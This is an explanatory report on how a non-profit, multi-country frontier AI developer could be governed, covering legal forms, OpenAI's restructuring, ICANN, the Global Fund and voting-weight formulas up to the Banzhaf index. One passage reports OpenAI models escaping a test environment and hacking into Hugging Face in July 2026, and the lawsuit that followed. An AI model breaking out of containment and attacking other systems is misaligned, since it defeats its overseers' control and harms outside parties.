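# Designing a non-profit international AI developer that represents all countries

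## What a non-profit international AI developer would be

A non-profit international AI developer would train advanced AI models, distribute no profits, and answer to many countries rather than to one government or one group of shareholders. No such organisation trains the most advanced models today. Companies do nearly all of that work, mostly in the United States and China. The idea appeals to governments that expect AI to reshape their economies but have no part in developing it.

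As a developer, the organisation would train models itself, with its own staff, on computers that it owns or rents. A charity that bought access to other developers' models and passed it on to poorer countries might do a lot of good, but it would not qualify. The organisation would train frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Because that level keeps rising, an organisation that trained one frontier model and then stopped would soon no longer have one.

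A non-profit organisation may earn a surplus, for instance by selling access to a model, but it may not pay that surplus out to those who own or control it. Lawyers call this rule the non-distribution constraint. It does not guarantee that an organisation will stay as it began. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, from the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), recounts that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started as a non-profit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital.

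The third feature is shared control. No single state or company could direct the organisation, and countries that build no frontier models would have enough influence to change some of its decisions. This is the hardest of the three features to define, because a national laboratory can easily have the other two.

### Developer, regulator, inspectorate, adviser

Most proposals for an "international AI organisation" would have it do something other than build AI. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts 49 such proposals into seven models, including building scientific consensus, enforcing restrictions and distributing benefits. Only one of the seven, joint research, comes close to building AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that international bodies could perform. One is "develop frontier AI",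 which is separate from setting standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper would assign both development and distribution to a public-private partnership called a Frontier AI Collaborative.

They were not sure that the organization should develop anything. They marked distributing access to AI with a "yes" as a way to spread beneficial technology, and developing frontier AI with a "maybe". This is a fair doubt about the whole project, since a country might get most of the benefits from models that other people built.

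A regulator writes binding rules for AI that others make. The European Union does this through its AI Act, which Natorski (2025) describes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* as the first legally binding international regulation of AI. A regulator needs lawyers and testers, but not a large data centre.

An inspectorate checks whether others follow the rules. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, report that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and three of OpenAI's founders have called for an "IAEA for AI", though the researchers themselves consider such centralisation premature. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts, was also sceptical. Its final report,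 *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), said that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. The body also thought the nuclear comparison weak, because nuclear weapons are costly to build and hard to hide, and it expected AI weapons to be neither.

A developer has no need to find secret data centres, so the point about hiding does not apply to it, but the point about expense applies even more strongly. Still, the advisory body wrote that if risks grew, a global mechanism might include commitments to pool resources for AI research and share the benefits.

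A scientific panel only advises. For example, the 40 experts on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess the evidence for governments but have no mandate to tell them what to do.

A developer makes the choices that regulators, inspectors and advisers respond to. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and that many decisions about training data, safeguards and access are therefore made inside those firms. An international developer would make some of these decisions outside private firms, but only for its own models. It would have no authority over anyone else's models, and it would need a regulator and inspectors as much as any company does.

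### What it takes to train a frontier model

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights or parameters. To set these numbers during training, a program has the model predict missing or following pieces of text, images and code, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the next prediction better. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then let the model attempt tasks and reinforce whatever worked.

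All this arithmetic runs for weeks or months on large numbers of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. ASML in Europe builds the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in East Asia manufactures the most advanced chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs them. According to the United Nations panel, a single provider holds 80% or more of the world market at each of these steps. Governments can also block sales. Ho and colleagues note that by 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had restricted exports of certain AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A developer that included China as a member and bought its chips from Nvidia would face this problem before it could train its first model.

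The chips need a site with a reliable supply of electricity, which excludes many places. Data in many languages is also needed. Model development reflects only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 living languages, although over 1,000 have enough of a digital presence for developers to include them properly. A new developer would also have to hire from the same pool of people as industry, which employed 70% of North American AI doctoral graduates in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, according to UNCTAD.

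The UN panel adds one more input, access to existing frontier models, which developers increasingly use to build the next generation. A latecomer must either depend on its competitors' models or do without them.

The United States and China produced nearly nine in ten of the world's notable AI models in 2025. US institutions produced 59, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions elsewhere 13. The United States also held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China held 15%. If neither country joined an international developer, its members would have at most a tenth of that computing power, and most of their share would already be in use for other work. The UN panel concludes that developing AI may now require coalitions of countries or other large backers to pool data, capital, computing power, energy and talent.

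### The decisions it would have to make

Proposals for such a coalition tend to describe an assembly and a board without specifying what they would vote on. It helps to list these decisions, because a scheme for dividing votes may handle one well and another badly.

- Admit members: who may join, on what terms, and whether the others can suspend or expel a member.
- Set the budget, including who owes how much and what happens when someone does not pay.
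- Choose what to train. A model that excels at mathematics and one that works well in a hundred neglected languages compete for the same chips.
- Fix the model specification, the written statement of how a model is meant to behave, which developers use in training it. Disagreements about religion, politics and free speech would have to end in an agreed text here.
- Deploy a model, meaning to judge it safe enough to offer, decide who gets it, and withdraw it if something goes wrong.
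- Release the weights, so that others can run and modify the model themselves. Users then keep sensitive data at home and nobody can cut them off. By the UN panel's assessment the developer also loses almost all ability to prevent misuse.
- Share the benefits: access to the models, any income from them, and whatever discoveries they lead to.
- Remove the leadership. Members who cannot dismiss the director have a weak hold on the seven decisions above.

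In a private company, the directors and executives make these decisions within whatever limits the law sets. Most governments have no part in them.

### Who is missing now

The best-known evidence of that absence comes from the United Nations advisory body, which examined seven AI governance initiatives from 2019 to 2024 that spanned regions and were outside the UN. The seven were principles from the OECD (whose members are mostly rich countries) and the G20, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, and declarations from the Global Partnership on AI, the G7, and the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 were party to none. These included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in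 Latin America and the Caribbean, while every country in the Western group was party to at least one.

The figure of seven means less than it seems to, because one of the sampled initiatives is a statement by G7 ministers. Only the G7's members could score seven out of seven, and all of them did. The figure of 118 is more reliable, but it also depends on the sample. The advisory body left out the UN's own instruments, including a resolution that the General Assembly had adopted unanimously.

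Later publications mostly repeat the number. UNCTAD took it from the advisory body in 2025, and the UN panel credited it to UNCTAD in July 2026. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) repeats it alongside a newer count from a safety index, in which only six of the 40 countries surveyed had signed all five of the main international declarations on AI safety. The newer count cannot update the old one because it covers different countries and declarations.

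As a headcount, 118 is out of date, because participation has widened since 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the nonbinding New Delhi Declaration at a summit in India in February 2026. Within days the total had reached 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Only 75 states had joined anything in the 2024 count, so unless 16 or more of the New Delhi signatories are organisations, some of the 118 have now signed something. In July 2026, all 193 member states had a seat at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Brookings describes as the first international AI forum to include them all.

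Signing a nonbinding declaration gives a country no say in what AI developers train. The advisory body accepted that small groups make sense early on, while governments are experimenting. But it argued for including more countries, both out of fairness to the people who live with the technology's effects and because small groups undermine their own aims. A safety norm does little to stop a race to the bottom if half the world never agreed to it.

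For a developer, the second ground is quite concrete. The UN panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse. It gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money platforms and local languages. Someone who knows those scams is most useful while the developer is still writing the specification and the tests.

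At the UN's annual debate in September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). The Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister objected to developing countries becoming "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier development but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping", according to Jahangir and Hendrix's *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026). These governments mostly asked for a voice in the rules and better access to the technology, which is less than a share in a developer. But influence over the rules and a share in a developer are connected, since countries that must choose between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones also have less influence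 over standards, as analysts argue in Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

### Legitimacy and speed

Including every country makes agreement harder. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, told an audience in Geneva in July 2026 that agreement among 193 member states is "almost impossible". Maas and Villalobos observe that clubs such as the G7 and the OECD can often move faster because their members already agree on a good deal.

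The scientific panel took 22 months to go from recommendation to first report, even though it binds nobody and needs no data centre. The advisory body recommended it in September 2024, the General Assembly created it in 2025, and its preliminary report came out in July 2026. AI changes a great deal in that time. The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, if members took a year to settle a question, leading systems would by then handle tasks three to eight times as long. Such delays could leave a developer without a frontier model, whereas a regulator would end up with late rules.

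But small groups are quick when their members already agree, and the countries that matter most to a frontier developer do not. The United States and China hold 90% of the computing power in the largest clusters and are building separate camps. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to found that organization, a body for cooperation and governance. The US State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of its own AI statement against "duplicative initiatives", according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. If each camp forms its own group, the world may end up further from a common developer than it would with a single assembly, even a slow one.

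Wide participation alone also does not make an organisation legitimate. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, value the UN as the only forum where every member country has an equal seat, but worry that its dialogue will be well attended and change nothing. A developer that gave every country a vote but never released a useful model would invite the same criticism.

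How much the conflict matters depends on the decision. Admissions, the budget and the model specification can wait for a yearly meeting, and they probably gain the most from wide consent. Withdrawing a model that has started to cause harm must happen faster than 193 governments can send instructions. Members who want a model will press for a quick decision on releasing its weights, but nobody can take the weights back afterwards, so a slow procedure may be better.

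## Legal form and what keeps the organisation non-profit

The founders of an international AI developer could sign a treaty, register a private non-profit in one country, or set up a foundation under national law with governments and others on its board. The choice affects who can rewrite the charter, who can take the organisation to court, and who gets its data centres and model weights if it closes.

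### A treaty organisation

Governments negotiate, sign and ratify a treaty, and the organisation comes into being once enough of them have ratified it. It is then an intergovernmental organisation, with states as its members and its own legal standing under international law.

Only the members of an intergovernmental organisation can change its charter, usually by a large majority vote followed by ratification. This protects the mission, but it may also make the charter too hard to change. In 1999 the members of the IAEA approved an amendment to enlarge its governing board, and 25 years later it still had no legal force because too few had ratified it. An AI developer with a charter this hard to amend would be stuck with rules based on what its founders believed about AI when they signed it.

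National courts usually cannot hear a case against such an organisation. Its treaty and an agreement with the host state (the country where it has its offices or data centres) normally protect its premises, files and funds, exempt it from tax, and shield staff from suits over their official work. Employees take their disputes to a special tribunal, but outsiders may have no court or tribunal to turn to. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and about 10,000 people died. When victims sued in New York, the courts dismissed the case because the UN was immune. People harmed by a model would be in the same position unless the treaty created a body to hear their claims.

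Immunity can also be narrower than founders expect. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, a 2019 case about an arm of the World Bank, the US Supreme Court held that the American statute on international organisations gives them only the immunity that foreign governments have. Foreign governments can be sued over their commercial activities, and selling access to a model would very likely count as a commercial activity.

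The treaty also determines who receives the organisation's assets if it dissolves. Under CERN's convention, for instance, the member states would share any surplus in proportion to what they had paid in. International law has no general non-distribution constraint, so the founders would have to write one into the treaty and make sure it also covers dissolution.

In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang argues that a world AI body should be founded by treaty, because a treaty can create binding safety standards and because equal standing in the assembly gives poorer countries leverage. Only the argument about leverage applies to a developer, since a developer binds nobody but itself. A treaty would be slow, however. Huang concedes that the IAEA's statute took many years to conclude, and suggests a framework treaty, with protocols added as members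 agree on them. American membership would be an extra difficulty because, as *International AI Institutions* notes, US policy has been moving from treaties towards nonbinding agreements.

### A private non-profit

A few people can create a private non-profit in days by filing papers in a place such as Delaware or California. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, is a private non-profit. Unless the founding papers provide otherwise, the board can usually amend the charter by its own vote and choose its own successors.

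A private non-profit has no immunities, so anyone it injures can sue it, and a court can order it to hand over documents or withdraw a model. Suing it for abandoning its mission is much harder. A charity has no shareholders, and the public it exists to serve generally has no right to bring a case, so American law leaves the task largely to the state's attorney general. OpenAI's non-profit is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's Attorney General represents its beneficiaries, "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware has about a million inhabitants, so nearly all of the eight billion beneficiaries have no vote in choosing their representative.

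If the non-profit closes, its assets must go to another charitable purpose, and the founders and directors get nothing. The private form is stricter on this point than CERN's convention.

### A foundation with governments on its board

Founders can also combine the two. They set up a foundation under national law, write statutes that give board seats to particular groups, and then ask the host state for immunities like those of a treaty organisation. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which finances health programmes in poorer countries, was set up this way. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, called for such a fund in April 2001, and it opened as a Swiss foundation in January 2002. Switzerland granted it immunities in 2004 and the United States in 2006.

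The Global Fund's board can amend its bylaws without any parliament's approval. Changing the purpose of a Swiss foundation is harder, because a public authority must approve it. Immunity makes the Global Fund hard to sue, so people with a grievance depend on its internal procedures or on arbitration clauses in their contracts. If a tax-exempt Swiss foundation dissolves, its remaining assets normally pass to another body with a public purpose.

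### Where the non-distribution constraint fails

A non-profit may own shares in an ordinary company, and that company may pay profits to its other shareholders. The non-profit then complies with the ban on distributing its own profits, even though most of the money goes to investors. A treaty organisation or a Swiss foundation could do the same unless its charter forbade it.

Dependence on investors works more slowly. They can attach conditions to each new round of funding, and a frontier developer will find it hard to refuse because it has to keep buying chips. The non-profit constraint also covers only money. It does not make a board pursue the mission well, or help directors keep the staff and computers if they fall out with the chief executive.

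All of this happened at OpenAI.

### OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that would make its findings public and royalty-free, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. In 2016, co-founder Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. He added that if he were an outsider, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never created the board.

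Money was the more pressing problem. The founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, but OpenAI received only about $130 million in donations, so in 2019 it created its for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, in return for a share of future profits capped at 100 times its initial investment. The cap was generous, since it allowed a return of $100 billion on $1 billion. The non-profit's own expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million the next year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In the same article, accounting professor Brian Mittendorf cautioned that tax forms are a poor guide to whether OpenAI was pursuing its mission, because its product might also be serving that mission.

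The non-profit's board still formally controlled everything, and Microsoft had no seat on it. On 17 November 2023 four directors dismissed Altman, by then chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many also had money at stake, because a sale of employee shares at a valuation of $86 billion was under way. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors left the board.

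The directors explained very little at the time, and the law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to worries about product safety, so this was not simply a case of profit defeating safety. Still, directors with a better case would have faced the same difficulty, because the staff could leave and Microsoft supplied the computers. An international developer would be safer if its members controlled the data centres and its staff held no shares, but it would then find hiring harder because its competitors pay partly in equity.

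In late 2024 investors put in another $6.6 billion, on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business within two years. That December the company wrote that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It proposed that the non-profit give up its absolute control, according to Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. Former employees, labour groups and other non-profits objected. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI dropped the proposal that the non-profit give up control.

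The recapitalisation of 28 October 2025 gave the investors conventional equity, ended the cap on profits and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose board must consider a public purpose alongside its shareholders, but can decide how to weigh the two.

OpenAI's *Our structure* says the non-profit, since renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company at closing, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, still put the stake at 26% in July 2026. The foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion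 in rights to further shares. That made it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It awarded about $41 million in grants that year, though it had held the new shares for only two months.

The foundation's powers matter more here than its wealth. They rest on a special type of share, Class N, and on a safety committee, under the terms of the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

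- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The power to remove is not exclusive, as the critics at Not For Private Gain point out.
- The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business, or create most other kinds of share that vote on directors.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. On safety questions the company's directors may consider only the mission.
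- The company must lend the foundation models, research and staff free of charge, within reason. If they disagree about how much, the foundation's board decides.

The foundation's control does not depend on its 26% stake. Bracy, who belongs to a coalition of campaigners, points out that the foundation could sell all its equity and still choose the board, and wants investors to be told this before they buy shares. For a non-profit, the right to choose the board is the best part of the design, because an owner can lose a majority of ordinary shares when the company issues more, but keeps that right however many new investors join. Anthropic, a rival developer, has a similar arrangement, in which a trust holds a single share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

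The weak point is the people who exercise these powers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile but detailed assessment from October 2026, counts 11 directors on the foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's. Most of the foundation's directors are therefore judging themselves when they assess whether the company's directors are serving the mission. One of the two exceptions, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline in the agreement. The assessment also lists contracts with businesses in which Altman and other directors hold personal stakes. Such contracts are another way to take value out of a non-profit without paying a dividend.

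The foundation's board may also give up the Class N shares. It must give California's Attorney General 21 days' notice of a change of control, but the memorandum includes no veto, so an Attorney General who objected would have to go to court in San Francisco. OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from the mission statement on its tax form for 2024 drew more attention but is fairly minor by comparison, because the mission in the non-profit's founding certificate, which the 2025 agreement left in place, still covers safe development.

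No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued, claiming that it had. He sought up to $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft for the foundation, the removal of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the dismantling of the for-profit. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had donated without conditions and so had no charitable trust to enforce, Michigan Public (2026) reported. In May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year time limit, and the judge agreed. The jurors did not reach the merits, according to Fortune (2026). Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reports that other claims in the case, mostly about competition, were still open months later. A government that funds an international developer would be wise to put its conditions in writing and to sue promptly if the developer breaks them.

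California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has been a more active enforcer, though under a different law. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when its models escaped from a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. The suit relies on a ban on unfair and fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026), which also applies to companies with no charitable mission. The safety committee's power to halt a release was of little use because the damage happened during testing. A developer's safety body also needs the power to stop tests and training runs.

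OpenAI's experience supports separating control from money, as the Class N share does, and giving an outside enforcer a right to information. It also supports barring anyone from sitting on both the non-profit's board and the board of its commercial arm, a rule OpenAI lacks. Keeping a profit cap would be more expensive than these safeguards. Two months after OpenAI removed its cap, SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment, and in June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*).

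### ICANN

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a Californian non-profit whose work affects every country. It coordinates the directory that matches internet names to numerical addresses, including national endings such as .br and .ke. From its founding in 1998, it worked under agreements with the US Department of Commerce. In 2014 the US government offered to give up its role, on condition that no intergovernmental or government-led body replaced it. Its contract with ICANN lapsed on 1 October 2016, after a federal judge in Texas refused a last attempt by four states to stop the handover.

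Much of that time went into deciding who would restrain the board once the US government no longer did. That role went to the Empowered Community, made up of five groups: the bodies for generic domains, country domains and network addresses, a committee for individual users, and a committee for governments. It can reject a budget, remove directors and block changes to the most important bylaws. To recall the whole board, four of the five groups must agree and no more than one may object. The Community is a legal entity under Californian law, so it can enforce these powers in court. Nobody has comparable powers over the board of OpenAI's foundation.

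Governments share one voice in five at ICANN, however many take part. Countries funding a frontier developer would probably want more say. ICANN also stayed under American law. Victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran tried to seize its .ir domain through American courts, and lost on appeal only in 2016. In 2020 California's Attorney General urged ICANN to block the sale of the non-profit registry for .org to a private equity firm for about $1.1 billion, which it did two weeks later. This kept a non-profit's asset out of investors' hands, but it relied on an official who answers only to Californians.

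*International AI Institutions* cites a proposal to copy ICANN for AI on the ground that ICANN produces workable internet policy. ICANN's Empowered Community looks worth copying if the founders have a couple of years to negotiate one. ICANN is not a useful model for raising capital, because it is funded by domain fees of very roughly $150 million a year and has never had to negotiate with investors.

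### The Global Fund's two-bloc vote

The Global Fund's board has 20 voting seats in two blocs of ten. In the donor bloc, governments hold eight seats, private foundations one and companies one. In the implementer bloc, developing countries hold seven and civil society three, including one for communities affected by the diseases. The board looks for consensus first. If that fails, a motion needs two-thirds of the members present in each bloc. When all members are present, that means seven votes in each bloc, so a motion backed by all ten donors and six implementers fails despite winning 80% of the votes.

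Donors therefore cannot buy a majority, and recipients cannot spend donors' money without the donors' consent. At an AI developer, the blocs might be the countries that pay for the chips and the countries that will mainly use the models. The rule would suit decisions on the budget and the model specification, which affect both blocs. It would be dangerous for decisions to withdraw a harmful model, because four members of either bloc could block the withdrawal. The founders could instead let a safety officer withdraw the model at once and require both blocs to agree before it returned to service.

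The Global Fund's board can be slow to agree even on ordinary business. In November 2006 it failed to choose a new executive director and had to restart the search, which lasted until the following February. Limited capital is a larger drawback. Nobody puts money into the Fund for a return, so nobody has a reason to press for its conversion into a company, but it depends on what governments and other donors pledge every three years. In November 2025 they pledged about $11 billion against a target of $18 billion. SoftBank put more than three times the amount pledged into OpenAI in a single investment.

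## How votes could be divided among countries

Within each bloc of the Global Fund's board, every seat has one vote. An AI developer open to all countries could also give every member one vote, although India and Nauru would then have equal votes if both joined. The alternative is weighted voting, in which each member's number of votes depends on population, money or another measure. Either way, the members must also agree on a threshold, the share of votes a proposal needs to pass.

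Weighted voting is less common than equal voting among intergovernmental organisations. Of 266 founded between 1944 and 2005, about 20% began with weighted voting, 45% with majority votes among equals and 35% with unanimity, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review that draws partly on language models. Organisations with large sums at stake, such as development banks, tend to prefer weighted votes, and a frontier AI developer would also have large sums at stake.

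### Equal votes, population votes and money votes

With equal votes, each of n members holds 1/n of the total, or 0.52% if all 193 UN members join. The justification is sovereign equality, the principle that all states have equal legal standing. A practical argument is that small countries notice things that large ones miss, but would have little influence under a formula based only on size.

The main objection to giving every country an equal vote is that people in small countries get far more voting power than people in large ones. Joseph Schwartzberg, an American professor who worked on UN reform for decades, calculated in an article for WFM Canada (2017) that the 129 least populous UN members make up just over two-thirds of the membership but have little more than 8% of the world's people. Financial contributions are even more uneven. The 129 members with the smallest assessed contributions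 (the payments that members owe under an agreed scale) together owed 1.6% of the UN's regular budget for 2019–2021, according to Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020), in *The General Assembly*. At an AI developer, a two-thirds majority of that kind could order a data centre and leave the minority to pay almost all of the cost. Equal votes also reward countries for splitting up. When Czechoslovakia became two states in 1993, its one vote in the General Assembly became two.

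If votes were divided by population, each country's share of the votes would equal its share of the members' total population. This treats people, rather than states, as equals. But each government would cast all of its country's votes together, including those of people who oppose it, and a few governments would hold a large share of the votes. China and India had 36.4% of the population of UN members in 2017, so together they could have blocked any decision that required a two-thirds majority.

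Contribution votes give each country a share of the votes equal to its share of total payments, much as a company gives votes to its shareholders. The rationale is that those who pay should decide how to spend the money. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Window of Opportunity to Overhaul the U.N. Scale of Assessments*, the United States proposed this rule for votes on the budget shortly before the Dumbarton Oaks conference of 1944, which drafted the plan for the UN. The objection is that the rule gives poor people less say because they are poor. Tricontinental, a campaigning research institute, points to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. Africa's 54 members have 326,033 votes there, while North America's two have 943,085. Africa also has more active IMF lending programmes than any other continent, so the countries that live with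 the IMF's conditions have little influence over them. An AI developer with contribution votes would probably repeat this pattern, since the countries that can contribute least often have no other way to influence frontier models.

Square-root voting falls between giving every country equal votes and giving votes in proportion to population. Each country's share of the votes is the square root of its population divided by the sum of all members' square roots. A country with 16 times as many people as another therefore gets four times as many votes. The aim is to give every citizen of every member country the same chance of affecting the result. Whether the formula achieves this depends on an assumption about how people vote, which critics mainly dispute.

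### Averages and double counts

Schwartzberg proposed an average for the General Assembly:

W = (P + C + M) / 3

W is a country's percentage of all votes. P is its percentage of the population of all members, C is its percentage of the contributions that members actually paid over the past five years, and M is its percentage of the membership, which is the same for every member. Populous poor countries gain from P, rich ones from C and small ones from M. Including C also means that a member that stops paying gradually loses votes, which is useful for a developer that needs funding.

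Schwartzberg (2004), in *Revitalizing the United Nations*, calculated the results for the UN's 191 members at the time. The United States would have had about 9.1% of votes, China 7.7%, Japan 7.3% and India 6.0%, while the smallest states would have had 0.17% each. Only 33 countries would have gained voting share. The combined share of the other 158 would have fallen from 83% to 38%, but Schwartzberg argued that they should accept this because 38% of the votes in an assembly with binding powers is worth more than 83% in one without them. A new AI developer would have an easier case to make, since no country has votes in it yet and a small country would be comparing its 0.17% with no share at all.

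It is hard to say why states, people and payments should each count for exactly a third of the average. Lopez-Claros and colleagues, who adopt a modified version of the formula, also warn that a government could lose votes by slowing its population growth or choosing a cleaner but slower-growing economy. They have misgivings about the part of the formula that is the same for every country, which they defend largely as a way to persuade small countries to agree. They would use the formula as a transitional arrangement.

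The IMF combines economic measures instead. Its formula, set out in the IMF's *2019 Quota Data Update* (2021), is:

Quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each term is a country's share of the world total. GDP is a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on GDP at market exchange rates and 40% on GDP at rates that allow for local prices. Openness is the amount of money that crosses a country's borders for trade, income and transfers. Variability is how much the country's receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are its official holdings of foreign currency, gold and similar assets. The exponent slightly reduces the largest shares. If one country's raw figure is 100 times another's, its quota share is about 79 times as large. The IMF then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

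A member's IMF quota determines how much it must be ready to lend and most of its votes. Each member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs (the IMF's unit of account) of quota, plus "basic votes", which are the same number for every member. The IMF fixes basic votes at 5.502% of the total, so each of its 191 members gets about 0.03% of all votes this way, which gives a small country very little voting power. The part of Schwartzberg's formula that is equal for all members would alone give each one nearly six times that share.

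The IMF formula favours countries with a large stake in the world economy and a lot of exposure to its crises, which makes some sense for a lender. Apart from GDP, its terms have no obvious bearing on AI. The more useful lesson for a developer is that the formula only guides negotiations over quotas. On data up to 2017, it would have given China 13.4% of quotas instead of 6.4%, and the United States 14.9% instead of 17.4%. A change of quotas needs 85% of the votes. The United States had 16.53% in April 2017, according to the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017), so no change can pass without its support. It is the only country with a veto, the ability to block a decision alone.

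Finance ministers of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and China, have called for IMF quotas that reflect members' positions in the world economy while protecting the shares of the poorest (TRT World, *BRICS finance ministers make unified proposal for IMF reforms*). The latest review raises every quota by 50%, which leaves the shares unchanged, and even that increase had not taken effect by April 2026, more than two years after its approval (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop*). *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026) notes that countries with larger shares are reluctant to give them up, and that Japan still has a slightly larger share than China. A developer could avoid this if its charter required votes to be recalculated automatically from the formula every few years, using new data.

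Members can count every vote twice instead of averaging two measures. O'Neill and Peleg (2000) describe a method called "count and account", in which the first count gives each member one vote and the second weights votes by money or another objective measure. A proposal must win a majority in both counts. The method resembles the Global Fund's rule, except that every country takes part in both counts, so nobody has to sort countries into donors and recipients. It also spares members from having to agree how many people or dollars should count as much as one state, but it gives opponents two chances to block a proposal.

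The European Union uses a double majority of states and people. Under the Treaty of Lisbon, a proposal in the Council, where national ministers vote, normally needs the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A proposal also passes without 65% of the population if no more than three countries fail to support it, which stops a few large countries from blocking everything. The double majority reflects both the equality of states and the equality of citizens. Critics say it takes influence from medium-sized countries, but testing that claim requires a way to measure influence.

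### Why votes are not power

*Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, by Słomczyński and Życzkowski, points out that a shareholder with 51% of a company's shares has 51% of the votes but, under a simple majority, all of the power. The other 49% of the votes can never change a result. One proposal for an international AI developer would give the United States 52% of the votes, which would let it decide any simple-majority vote alone.

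The usual measure of voting power is the Banzhaf index, named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who published it in 1965. Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist, had worked out the same idea in 1946 while thinking about the new UN. To calculate it:

1. List every possible coalition, meaning every set of members who might vote yes together. With M members there are 2^M coalitions, including the empty one.
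2. Mark those with enough votes to pass a proposal.
3. For each member, count the passing coalitions that would fail if that member left. The member is decisive in these.
4. Divide each member's count by the sum of all members' counts.

The result is a member's share of power. Dividing the count by 2^(M−1) instead gives the absolute index, the probability that the member is decisive if every coalition is equally likely.

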